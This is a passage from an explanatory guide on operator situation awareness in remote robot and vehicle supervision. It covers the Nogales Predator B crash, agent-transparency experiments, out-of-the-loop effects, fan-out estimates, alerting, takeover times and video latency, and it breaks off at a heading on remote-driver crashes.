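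Designers can also look for likely confusions before they build anything. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts an existing hazard-analysis method to find them. In the general method, analysts list each command, ask when it would cause harm, and work out why someone might give it then. Switching a rescue robot from safe mode to teleoperation is harmful if the robot stopped for a real obstacle. An operator who mistook the stop for a false alarm would make that switch, so the analysis could have predicted the Plexiglas accident.

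### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed about ten nautical miles north-west of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection was using the aircraft to patrol the border at night, and a contractor's pilot was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista.

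The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a condition lever, whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
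| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, with the engine off | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, a position that would stop the engine when flight control switched to the second console.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in its *Brief of Accident* (2007). The pilot took over the flight at 3 a.m. A screen on the first console then went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to transfer control to the second console, as the design allowed. The checklist for this had five items: turn on the stability system, check the ignition, and match three sets of lever positions to those on the first console. The pilot checked the stability system and the ignition. He later said he had been in a hurry and had not used the checklist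 or matched the levers.

The pilot transferred control at 03:32:57 with the second console's condition lever in the middle position, so the fuel valve closed. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared on a lower screen. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. A technician in the station recalled him saying that the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground radio link because the aircraft was programmed to climb and fly a set route when it lost contact, but without engine power it could only descend. The station lost all data at 03:35:03, and the aircraft hit the ground at about 03:50.

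The second console was in fact working. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The engine normally restarted automatically when the lever was forward, but moving the lever had no effect with the link switched off. Switching off the link was therefore the wrong response to a stopped engine, although it was a reasonable response to a frozen console. A satellite link could have carried some commands, but the aircraft had shut it down to save battery power after the engine stopped.

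The crew did not recognise the engine failure for several reasons. The upper display on the second console did not show flight data, because camera operators did not need it. The lower screen highlighted several warnings in no order of urgency. Every fault triggered the same tone, which the technician thought was about the satellite link. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. An instructor who came in later saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but by then the aircraft had descended out of radio contact.

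The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor that Customs and Border Protection required for this pilot. It listed the repeated console freezes and poor maintenance among the contributing factors. The letter gives more weight to the lever's two functions, and mentions that a Coast Guard crew accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft in the same way in July 2004, but restarted it. Two crews had made the same mistake with this design in less than two years, so others were likely to make it too, even if this pilot could have avoided it.

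### What would have caught the mismatch

Following the third item on the checklist would have revealed the mismatch before the transfer. But a checklist works only if someone uses it, often under pressure. The procedure also called for the technician to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist, but this did not happen. A station log recorded 16 freezes since the previous December, and the NTSB found that the organisations involved had come to accept them as routine.

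The second console could have displayed what a transfer of control would do before the pilot made it, for example "Taking control now will stop the engine". This message would have been better than showing the two lever positions, because the pilot would not have had to remember what the middle position meant.

An interlock would have worked even if the pilot hadn't looked at the screen. After the crash, designers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles didn't match. The NTSB could not judge this proposal because it had not received the details. Such a block could also let a harmless mismatch keep a pilot at a broken console that he needs to leave immediately. It would be safer to block only transfers that would shut down a running engine, and to show the pilot which lever to move.

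A separate control for the camera's iris would have prevented this confusion. Engines also stop for other reasons, so the station needed a distinctive engine-out alarm as well. It could have warned the crew during the two minutes before the station lost contact. The NTSB recommended presenting visual and audible warnings of critical faults in order of urgency.

The controls on any robot can fail to match its settings after the operator or mode changes. For example, if a slider sets camera brightness in one mode and maximum speed in another, a ground robot could lurch forward when the operator takes over.

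### What the robot will do next

The aircraft could have surprised the Nogales crew even if its engine had kept running. The procedure for a lost link called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but the pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet. The aircraft only had permission to fly between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. The NTSB found that pilots did not know the first part of the route the aircraft would actually fly after losing contact. A display of the aircraft's current condition would not have shown them this route.

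An intention can be anything from a whole mission to the next turn of a wheel. Zhou and colleagues label a robot's activity at five levels: its goal, subgoal, action, motion and joint state. For the delivery robot described earlier, the goal is to deliver a meal, the subgoal is to cross the side road, and the action is to wait. Its motion is "idle", but it would also be "idle" if the robot were stuck on the kerb. The operator therefore needs to see the action and subgoal, such as "Waiting to cross", to know whether the robot needs help.

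Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a three-level model of what an interface should show about an agent, meaning software that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the results it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the predictions. At the kerb, the display could show "Waiting to cross" (Level 1), "Car approaching from the left" (Level 2) and "Expect to cross in 8 seconds, give or take 3" (Level 3).

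Chen and colleagues based their levels on Endsley's, but theirs describe what the interface provides rather than what a person has understood. An operator may ignore a screen that provides all three. The levels of transparency also don't have to build on one another. An operator with only a few seconds to decide may need the proposed action and its likely result but not the reasons.

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to reduce trust when the agent is unreliable. The aim is for operators to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and accurate information about uncertainty can help them do this. Suppose an agent recommends 100 routes, of which 20 are bad, and an operator has time to check 25. If the agent marks 25 routes as doubtful and 15 of these are bad, an operator who checks them and corrects the bad ones ends up with 95 good routes. If the marks are random, the 25 routes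 will include only about 5 bad ones, and the operator ends up with about 85 good routes.

### What the transparency experiments found

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments based on the model. In one, people watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each person used four displays in varying order and answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what it would do next.

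| Information on the display | Result |
|---|---|
| Robot's goal, location, supplies and view of its surroundings | Basis for comparison |
| The same, plus the main reason for its action | No reported gain in awareness |
| The same, plus predicted arrival time and use of supplies | Better understanding than with the second display, better prediction than with the first two |
| The same, plus uncertainty | No further gain in awareness |

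People trusted the robot more with the third display than with the first two. Workload did not differ between the displays. The effects on awareness and trust were modest. The choice of display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in understanding and 10 per cent of the variation in trust. Perception of basic facts did not improve, which is unsurprising because every display included them.

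Oddly, understanding (Level 2) improved when the display added predictions, which belong to Level 3. The predictions may have made the robot's reasons easier to follow. If the display shows that the direct route would use up most of the robot's supplies, the operator can see why the robot is taking a detour. The experiment suggests that a prediction is a better use of space on a small screen than a reason alone.

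The same review describes RoboLeader, an agent that recommends route changes to an operator guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. When RoboLeader had a lot of autonomy, operators tended to accept its recommendations too readily. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether having the agent explain its reasons would prevent this. In their first experiment it did, but operators became complacent again when the agent added ambiguous information. In the second experiment, the reasons had little effect.

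In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several kinds of uncrewed vehicle with help from a planning agent. People performed better and trusted the agent more when it was more transparent. This supports the model, but many of these experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they relied on simulated missions. They are better evidence that people can use this kind of information than that it prevents accidents in the field.

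### Objections to showing more

Chen and colleagues warned that more information should increase workload, because operators have more to read. The evidence is mixed. Mercado and colleagues found no added workload, and *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) concludes from two studies that transparency need not add any. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, however, people who saw how accurate and uncertain the sensors were identified more targets correctly but decided more slowly and reported more work. A few extra seconds matter little to someone choosing a route for tomorrow, but a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres while its remote driver reads for two seconds.

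People may also dislike information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that operators of uncrewed vehicles performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, but found it less usable. Designers who rely on satisfaction ratings could therefore remove useful information.

A harder problem is an explanation that sounds convincing but is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's software mistakes a parked van for an approaching car. The display shows "Waiting for car from the left", and the operator turns the camera left and sees a vehicle, which seems to confirm the explanation. The robot could then wait for a long time. If the software instead misses a moving car, the display shows "Road clear". The software bases its explanation on the same faulty reading as its decision, so the operator can't treat their agreement as evidence that the decision is right.

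How reliable an explanation is also depends on how the software produces it. A message generated directly by the rule that stopped the robot at least identifies the right rule. A separate language model that writes the explanation from the camera picture and the robot's movements can give a plausible reason that had no part in the decision. In both cases, the display should show the evidence, such as the detected vehicle in the video and its measured speed, so that the operator can check it with another sensor. A measured speed of zero would have revealed the mistake about the van.

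*A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who regularly work with robots. It found that the awareness a person needs changes with the surroundings, the task and the abilities of the rest of the team. Too little awareness can lead to missed or late actions, and too much can overload people. An operator needs to know little about a capable robot on an easy route, but much more when the route becomes difficult. The interviews cannot show how often too much information causes harm, but they are a good argument against constantly displaying every reason for the robot's behavior. They also suggest making the display adapt to the situation, but this again creates the problem of changes that the operator didn't command. A reasonable compromise is to keep the essential status in a fixed place and let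 the operator open the detailed reasons when needed.

### A checklist for the status display

A good display should let the operator see the robot's mode, condition and intentions at a glance, along with the camera's direction. Designers can check this with a flash test, one of the methods in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, by showing people the screen for a moment and then asking what they took in.

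| Question | Weak indication | Better indication |
|---|---|---|
| Is this picture live? | Video without a time | Running clock in the picture, and a grey screen when frames stop arriving |
| Who is in control? | Console number | "Robot is driving, you are supervising" |
| What does the mode allow? | "SAFE" | "Safe mode: keeps 10 cm from obstacles" |
| Did the mode change without a command? | A different word in the corner | A sound and "Changed to safe mode: position uncertain" |
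| Is the robot obeying the last command? | "Speed 0" | "Forward commanded, robot not moving" |
| Why has it stopped? | "Blocked" | "Stopped by safe mode: sonar detects obstacle on right", with a mark in the video |
| Which fault is most urgent? | Several red lines and one tone | The most urgent fault at the top, with its own sound |
| What will it do next? | Nothing | "Will cross when the road is clear" |
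| What will it do if the link fails? | A setting on another screen | "If contact is lost: stay at kerb" |
| What will change if I take control? | Nothing | "Speed control is at maximum: move to zero first" |

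## Watching robots that work by themselves

A status display helps only if the operator looks at it and works out what it means. People who watch automation instead of doing the task themselves tend to notice problems later and to be less ready to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, after the loop of sensing, deciding and acting that the person has left. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes how people in this position miss changes, trust the automation too much, lose track of the system's state and gradually lose the skill to control it by hand. These effects are worse when the automation fails.

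### How awareness fades

Someone who watches for rare events for a long time starts to miss them. An operator whose four delivery robots have crossed every road safely for two hours may not notice a cyclist on the screen. This lapse of vigilance is a Level 1 error because the information was available but the operator did not perceive it.

Operators can also rely on the automation so much that they stop checking it. Kaber and Endsley associate this mainly with highly reliable automation, which people easily trust. That trust is partly justified. If a robot misjudges one crossing in 1,000, and checking a crossing takes 10 seconds, the operator spends almost three hours on checks for every mistake found. Skipping any one check is very unlikely to cause an accident, but an operator who skips them all will miss every mistake.

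Watching a robot also takes less thought than driving one. A driver has to work out how nearby people and vehicles are moving to decide where to go next, while someone watching only has to agree with the robot's choices. This passive processing mainly harms comprehension (Level 2), because the watcher sees the same objects but has less reason to work out how they relate.

Finally, automation can hide the signs of trouble. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific in the 1980s. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A delivery robot with a dragging left wheel could keep a straight course by driving that wheel harder. A remote driver would have to keep steering to the right and would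 soon suspect a fault, but a supervisor would see nothing unusual until the motor reached its limit.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested people on a navigation task using an expert system, an early kind of AI software that applies stored rules. Its help ranged from none to making the decisions for them. When it failed, participants had to decide alone, and those who had lost awareness under automation took longer. They still perceived the basic facts (Level 1) but understood less of what the facts meant (Level 2).

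Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. This fits their result, since people who had stopped paying attention should have missed basic facts too. But a laboratory session is too short for boredom or long habit to take full effect, so lapses of vigilance may matter more in an eight-hour shift. The causes also need different remedies. Shorter shifts help a bored operator, but someone who has only been agreeing with a robot's choices needs a larger role in making them.

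### Does more automation mean less awareness?

In 2014, researchers combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four stages and counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages or did more of the work within a stage. The table applies these stages to the delivery robot at the kerb.

| Stage | What the software does | What the operator still does |
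|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Highlights moving vehicles in the video | Judges the danger, decides and gives the command |
| Analysing information | Estimates that a car will arrive in 6 seconds | Decides whether to cross and gives the command |
| Selecting an action | Recommends waiting | Accepts or rejects the advice and gives the command |
| Carrying out the action | Waits, then crosses | Watches and intervenes |

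For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each of several measures. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the measure tended to rise with more automation and negative if the measure tended to fall.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
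| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, one of the 18, the amount of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with awareness, and the same correlation with performance after the breakdown.

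The evidence on awareness is less certain. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The average is barely significant in a one-sided test, which assumed the direction of the effect in advance. The researchers recorded only whether each difference was significant, so the correlations show how consistent the effects were but little about their size.

The experiment closest to robot operation supports the trade-off. Li, Wickens and two colleagues studied simulated control of a robotic arm in routine and abnormal conditions. A then-unpublished experiment by the same four researchers had the strongest results in the meta-analysis. In that experiment, performance rose with every increase in automation, while workload and awareness fell.

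The trade-off looked steepest where software went from analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure seems to come from only two of the six, so it is weak support for a general rule. Still, a plausible explanation is that people don't have to keep thinking about the situation when software chooses each action for them.

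### The dispute about realistic work

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, mostly on simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During each run, a valve that should have closed stayed open. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or reduce their workload, and their measured awareness rose.

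In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technical systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree. If so, an effect found in a simple task may not appear in a control room, no matter how often researchers repeat the simple experiment. Professionals also know their plant far better than students know a game they have just learned.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had carried out the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their main objection is that the valve failed while the computer support kept working. Working software that helps people manage faults could well improve their handling of a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support disappears or gives wrong advice.

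This objection is fair, but the experiment is still relevant to supervisors. A delivery robot can get stuck on a kerb while its software works correctly, and its operator then faces a problem much like the stuck valve. If the software overlooks a car, the operator faces the kind of failure Wickens and colleagues mean. Good performance on the first problem is not evidence of how well operators would handle the second.

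Wickens and colleagues also criticise the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the measure partly tests general knowledge of the plant, which is a serious weakness. The crews answered the questions at the end of each run, when they may already have worked out what had happened. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which agrees with the lumberjack effect. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault.

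Both sides say more evidence is needed from experts doing realistic work. Wickens and colleagues call the question open for complex settings, although they still think the effect exists. Neither side disputes that out-of-the-loop accidents happen. In a collection of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58 per cent involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. These were professionals in real aircraft, but such a collection leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

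Findings on partly automated cars are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). In some studies, but not all, drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. A remote supervisor who looks away may get no sign that anything has changed, whereas a driver can still feel the car brake.

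Designers have some guidance even though the dispute is unsettled. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached the centre, with ten divisions of work between person and software. The students eliminated the most boxes when they made the plans and the software helped carry them out, and fewer when the software joined in the planning. The meta-analysis found no single best degree of automation, but it similarly recommends that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

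A delivery robot could follow this advice by asking its operator "Cross now or wait?" at difficult junctions instead of deciding alone. Displays that explain the robot's plans can also help. But the operator needs time to look at the junction and answer, and nobody supervises the other robots during that time.

### How many robots can one person operate?

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. Scholtz and colleagues list it among six measures proposed by Olsen and Goodrich, two researchers in human-robot interaction. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it ready for the next such period. The formula is:

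fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works acceptably for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. During the 60 seconds, the operator can attend to three other robots for 20 seconds each, so one operator can handle four robots, a fan-out of 60/20 + 1 = 4.

This calculation leaves out the time an operator needs to regain awareness after switching robots. The operator has to find out where the next robot is, which way its camera points and what it was doing. If this takes 15 seconds, the interaction time is 35 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/35 + 1 = 2.7, so the operator can manage two robots. With three, a full round would take 105 seconds, but each robot needs attention every 95 seconds, so every robot would perform poorly for 10 seconds in each round.

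A better display can cut the rebuilding time, and better autonomy can lengthen the neglect time. Autonomy alone would have to raise the neglect time from 60 to 105 seconds to bring the fan-out back to four robots. Even that may not be enough, because more can change during a longer absence. If rebuilding awareness then takes 25 seconds instead of 15, the fan-out is only 3.3. Doubling a robot's neglect time therefore probably won't double the number of robots an operator can manage.

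### Why the practical number is lower

The formula gives an upper limit because it describes robots that need help one after another at regular intervals. Real robots sometimes need help at the same moment. For example, the neglect and interaction times of the four robots might vary randomly around their averages of 60 and 20 seconds. If both times follow exponential distributions, a common assumption in queueing theory, the operator has nothing to do for about a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits an average of 21 seconds for it.

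A delivery robot that waits for its operator on a wide pavement loses a little time, but one that has stopped halfway across a road may cause an accident. Neglect time should therefore be measured on the most demanding part of the route rather than averaged over quiet streets.

The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to discover which robot needs help. If a robot stops without reporting a problem, its performance drops at once, but the operator may not return to it for minutes. A robot driving towards the wrong address is even harder to notice because it looks normal. Continually scanning all the robots for such failures takes time already allotted to other robots in the calculation.

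Whoever measures neglect time also chooses what level of performance is acceptable. Someone who wants to show that one person can run ten robots can lengthen the neglect time by accepting slower deliveries or more collisions. A claim about fan-out is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the performance threshold.

Kenan and colleagues note that research often assumes one person operates several robots, but in real critical missions each robot usually has its own operator or even a team. Better software may change current practice, but this caution makes sense where robots enter radioactive buildings or carry casualties, because a robot left waiting for an operator can endanger the whole mission.

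Adding operators has drawbacks too. In Kenan and colleagues' simulated nuclear plant, pairs who shared a display rated their workload at 38.2 out of 100 when they sat together and 57.7 when they sat apart. Operators in the same room can point at a screen or see what their partner is looking at, while separated operators have to say everything aloud. An organisation that splits its robots between two operators should seat them together if it can.

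Fan-out does not describe group control well, because the operator's work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of robots. The tablet users described earlier, for example, marked dangerous areas for a swarm of 20 simulated robots, so one action could affect many of them. However, one mistaken mark can also send many robots into danger, and a single trapped robot is easier to overlook among 20.

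### What draws an operator's attention

An operator with several robots has to choose where to look. *Attune*, the eye-tracking tool from the experiment described earlier, is meant to help designers influence that choice. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a hospital where one robot is doing something risky. The other robots should not attract the operator's attention then, so a designer might have them postpone conspicuous movements.

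The tool first identifies shifts of gaze between camera views. It normally counts a shift only if the person looked at both views for at least a tenth of a second, which excludes views the eyes passed over. The operator explains some of the shifts, a language model suggests explanations for others, and the software summarises the recurring patterns in an "attention profile", which the operator then reviews. The review is important because the language model can suggest a plausible but wrong reason for a glance.

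Because these patterns vary from person to person, a layout that works for one operator may distract another. Profiles are limited because the tool selects shifts only from the last five minutes of a session, while the participant still remembers them. Someone watching two robots in a short test may also behave quite differently after six hours with eight. For now, a profile is a good starting point for arranging a screen, but designers should check it again during real work shifts.

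A robot that moves gently to avoid distracting the operator may look much the same when it is stuck as when it is moving. The interface therefore needs another way to draw attention to a stuck robot, such as a coloured border around its video.

### Watching continuously or waiting for alerts

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways of supervising a fleet. Operators can watch the camera feeds continuously, or do other work and respond to alerts.

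Continuous watching lets the operator see what led up to a problem. Someone who saw a delivery robot turn away from a blocked pavement understands why it is now waiting at an unexpected corner. But this benefit depends on attention, which fades during long quiet periods and must be split among more video feeds as the fleet grows. An operator who divides their time equally among eight feeds sees each robot for only an eighth of the shift.

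Alerts spare the operator hours of watching, and they can direct the operator to a robot whose trouble isn't visible in the video, such as one with an overheating motor. But when an alert arrives, the operator may not know where the robot is or what it has already tried, and has to build all three levels of awareness while the problem continues. This takes 15 seconds in the fan-out example, and may take longer if the operator was doing unrelated work.

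People who rely on alerts also tend to treat silence as evidence that all is well. In 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 took off from Detroit with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. Kaber and Endsley report that the crew relied on an automatic warning, which failed to work, and did not check the settings themselves. The plane crashed, killing all but one person on board. Similarly, a fleet operator can't tell from silence alone whether a robot is fine or its fault detector isn't working. Regular test signals, with the time of the last successful test shown on the screen, would reveal a broken detector.

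A working detector still makes mistakes. Suppose a fleet makes 300 crossings in a shift and three go wrong. If the detector catches 90 per cent of the problems and raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the safe crossings, the operator gets about 18 alerts, of which fewer than three are real. About once every three shifts, a crossing goes wrong without any alert. Making the detector more sensitive would catch more of these cases but add false alarms, and operators who get too many false alarms soon learn to dismiss alerts.

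It is usually better for the operator to respond to alerts and also look at every robot at regular intervals. With ten robots and a three-second glance at each, one round takes 30 seconds. A round every five minutes takes a tenth of the operator's time and finds a robot that is stuck without sending an alert after two and a half minutes on average, as long as the problem is visible at a glance. To keep these checks from becoming automatic, the interface could prompt the operator to predict what a robot will do next. Predicting requires active thought, and a wrong prediction shows the operator that their picture of that robot is out of date.

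### Helping the operator catch up

If an alert reads only "Robot 3 needs help", the operator has to find out everything else. A better alert gives the robot's location, what has happened, what the robot has tried and how long the operator has to respond. "Robot 3, halfway across Mill Road, blocked by a parked car, traffic approaching" lets the operator start at Level 2. When several alerts arrive together, the interface should rank them by the harm that waiting could cause. Otherwise the operator may help a robot with a jammed lid before the one blocked in the road.

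A still picture and a sentence can't show movement, so a short replay is useful when the operator needs to know how the problem developed. One possible model is the replay in Zhou and colleagues' tool, which starts five seconds before the person's gaze shifted and ends half a second after. The tool's timeline covers the 90 seconds before the shift and the 30 seconds after, but gives 60 per cent of its width to the 30 seconds immediately before. Users can examine the likely cause closely and still see earlier events. Zhou and colleagues found structured replay helpful for explaining glances. They did not use it to prepare operators for an intervention, but a timeline centred on an alert could have the same layout.

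If a replay cuts the time needed to rebuild awareness from 15 seconds to 10, the fan-out in the earlier example rises from 2.7 to 3. A replay won't help if the operator watches 20 seconds of video to learn something they could have read in one sentence. The situation also keeps changing during a replay, so the live picture should stay on the screen. The replay needs an obvious label and border so that operators don't steer in response to a car that has already gone.

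Operators also lose awareness at shift changes. The next operator can see the robots' current positions but not what the previous one changed or planned to do. A handover summary should include open problems, instructions that the robots have not yet carried out, and any setting that differs from normal. In the delivery-robot case, the summary would show that the camera still points left because the last operator was looking at a parked van.

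Software can write much of this summary from its records, but the records don't include what the operator suspected. The log may show three stops at the same corner, but not that the operator thought the kerb was damaging a wheel. The departing operator should add such suspicions, and each entry in the summary should link to the video or reading it is based on. Before taking over, the new operator can say aloud what each robot is doing and what it will do next, so that the departing operator can correct any mistakes before leaving.

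## Taking control and answering the robot's questions

Once an operator understands the situation of a robot in trouble, they can drive it or give it the information it lacks and let it drive itself. Companies that run driverless road vehicles differ on which of these they allow. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can give only information or advice. Tesla replied that its operators may also drive a robotaxi as a last resort.

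### Before the operator moves the robot

Suppose a parked car is blocking delivery robot 3 halfway across Mill Road. The operator gets the alert and decides to drive the robot round the car. The operator should go through six steps in order.

1. Find out where the robot is and which way it is facing. In the middle of a road, standing still is dangerous, so there is less time for the other steps.
2. Check where the camera points, and centre it unless there is a reason to leave it turned.
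3. Look at the surroundings, including the sides and rear, and make sure the picture is live.
4. Read the autonomy mode and the settings of the controls, such as the speed limit.
5. Find the reason for the stop, and look for it in the picture.
6. Move a short distance slowly, and continue only if the robot does what the operator expected.

The operator needs to know the camera's direction to interpret the picture, and the mode to tell which rule stopped the robot. If no reason for the stop is visible, the robot may have detected something the camera doesn't show, as it did at the Plexiglas panel. The last step is a check on the others. If the operator pushes the stick forward and the whole scene slides sideways, the camera probably isn't facing forward. Discovering this after half a metre is likely to be harmless.

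The operator may not have time for all six steps when traffic is approaching. If the display shows location, camera direction and mode at a glance, the operator can use the time to check the surroundings and find out why the robot stopped. A robot that can safely reach the kerb by itself should go there before it asks for help.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* found no published description of how an operator takes over a vehicle, so it asked nine people with at least a year's experience of teleoperation to lay out the steps. The template had five phases: the vehicle drives itself, control passes to the operator, the operator drives or advises, control passes back, and the vehicle drives itself again. Giving each handover its own phase is sensible because it gives the operator time to look around before having to steer. Before handing back control, the operator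 should check that the vehicle is out of the traffic and undo temporary changes, such as a turned camera or a raised speed limit.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements come from people in partly automated cars or simulators. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 people drove a simulated car at 70 mph and took control from the automation when prompted. Nothing urgent was happening, and they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives a similar range of 3 to 20 seconds from other studies.

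These figures probably understate how long people need to become aware of the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a research review, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds therefore has a short takeover time even if they don't know what is in the next lane. In one experiment with heavily distracted drivers, 90 per cent had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds, but they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers treated as signs of awareness.

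Remote operators may well need longer because they haven't been in the vehicle and can't feel it move. Clare Mutzenich tested what helps them in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022). People who watched driving videos showed worse awareness when the screen included a rear view as well as the front view. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree videos in a headset instead of on a screen. Participants watched recordings and didn't drive, so the results apply best to the moments before a takeover. The first result suggests hiding the rear view until the operator asks for it or selects reverse.

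Because these times vary so widely, a moving vehicle should not depend on a remote person taking over promptly. According to Tesla's letter, its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

### The screen shows the past

Even an operator who has taken every step sees the car where it was a moment ago. At 10 mph, a car covers about 4.5 metres per second. If the video takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the car has moved 1.1 metres by the time the operator sees the picture. If a command takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car, the car will be 2.2 metres past its position in the picture when the command arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly.

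A real operator might need a second to notice an obstacle and brake. In that case, the car travels 6.7 metres before the brakes engage and another 3.3 metres while slowing at 3 metres per second squared, so the obstacle has to be at least 10 metres away when the camera records it. At 2 mph, the same calculation gives about 1.5 metres.

Latency causes an awareness error when the operator treats the delayed picture as current, as in the delivery robot's road crossing. The operator has to predict the present from a past image, so even a Level 1 question ("How far is the fence?") requires Level 3 prediction. People can get used to a delay only if it is steady. Displaying the delay as a number, such as "250 ms", doesn't help much because the operator still has to multiply it by the robot's speed to work out how far the robot has moved.

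Nielsen and colleagues tested how delay affects driving with the integrated 3-D display and with separate windows. Eighteen people drove a simulated robot through mazes, using both displays at delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second between a command and the display's response.

| Delay | Time saved with the integrated display | Reduction in collisions with the integrated display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 27% | 84% |
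| 0.5 s | 26% | 65% |
| 1 s | 19% | 27% |

People using the integrated display with half a second of delay took about as long as they did using separate windows with no delay, and ten of the 18 were faster. The researchers suggest that the integrated display makes it easier to anticipate how the robot will respond. But its advantage in avoiding collisions had shrunk by two-thirds at a delay of one second, perhaps because the robot on the screen was also a second behind the real one.

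A predictive display is meant to show the present instead. Nielsen and colleagues used a method called quickening in their path-following experiment, which had a one-second delay. When the operator gave a command, the software used the measured delay to move the robot and the viewpoint through the virtual scene immediately, so the operator could see the command's effect without waiting for the robot to report it.

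The prediction covers only the robot's own movement. If a wheel slips, the drawn robot gets ahead of the real one until new sensor readings correct it. A child who steps off the kerb just after the camera takes a picture doesn't appear until the next picture arrives, however well the software predicts the car's movement. The display should therefore draw the predicted position as an outline over the video, so that the operator can see what is measured and what is predicted.

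When the delay is long or unsteady, the operator can drive the vehicle a short distance, stop, and wait for the picture to update. This is slow, but it suits a vehicle that only has to get out of a dead end.

### Three crashes under remote drivers

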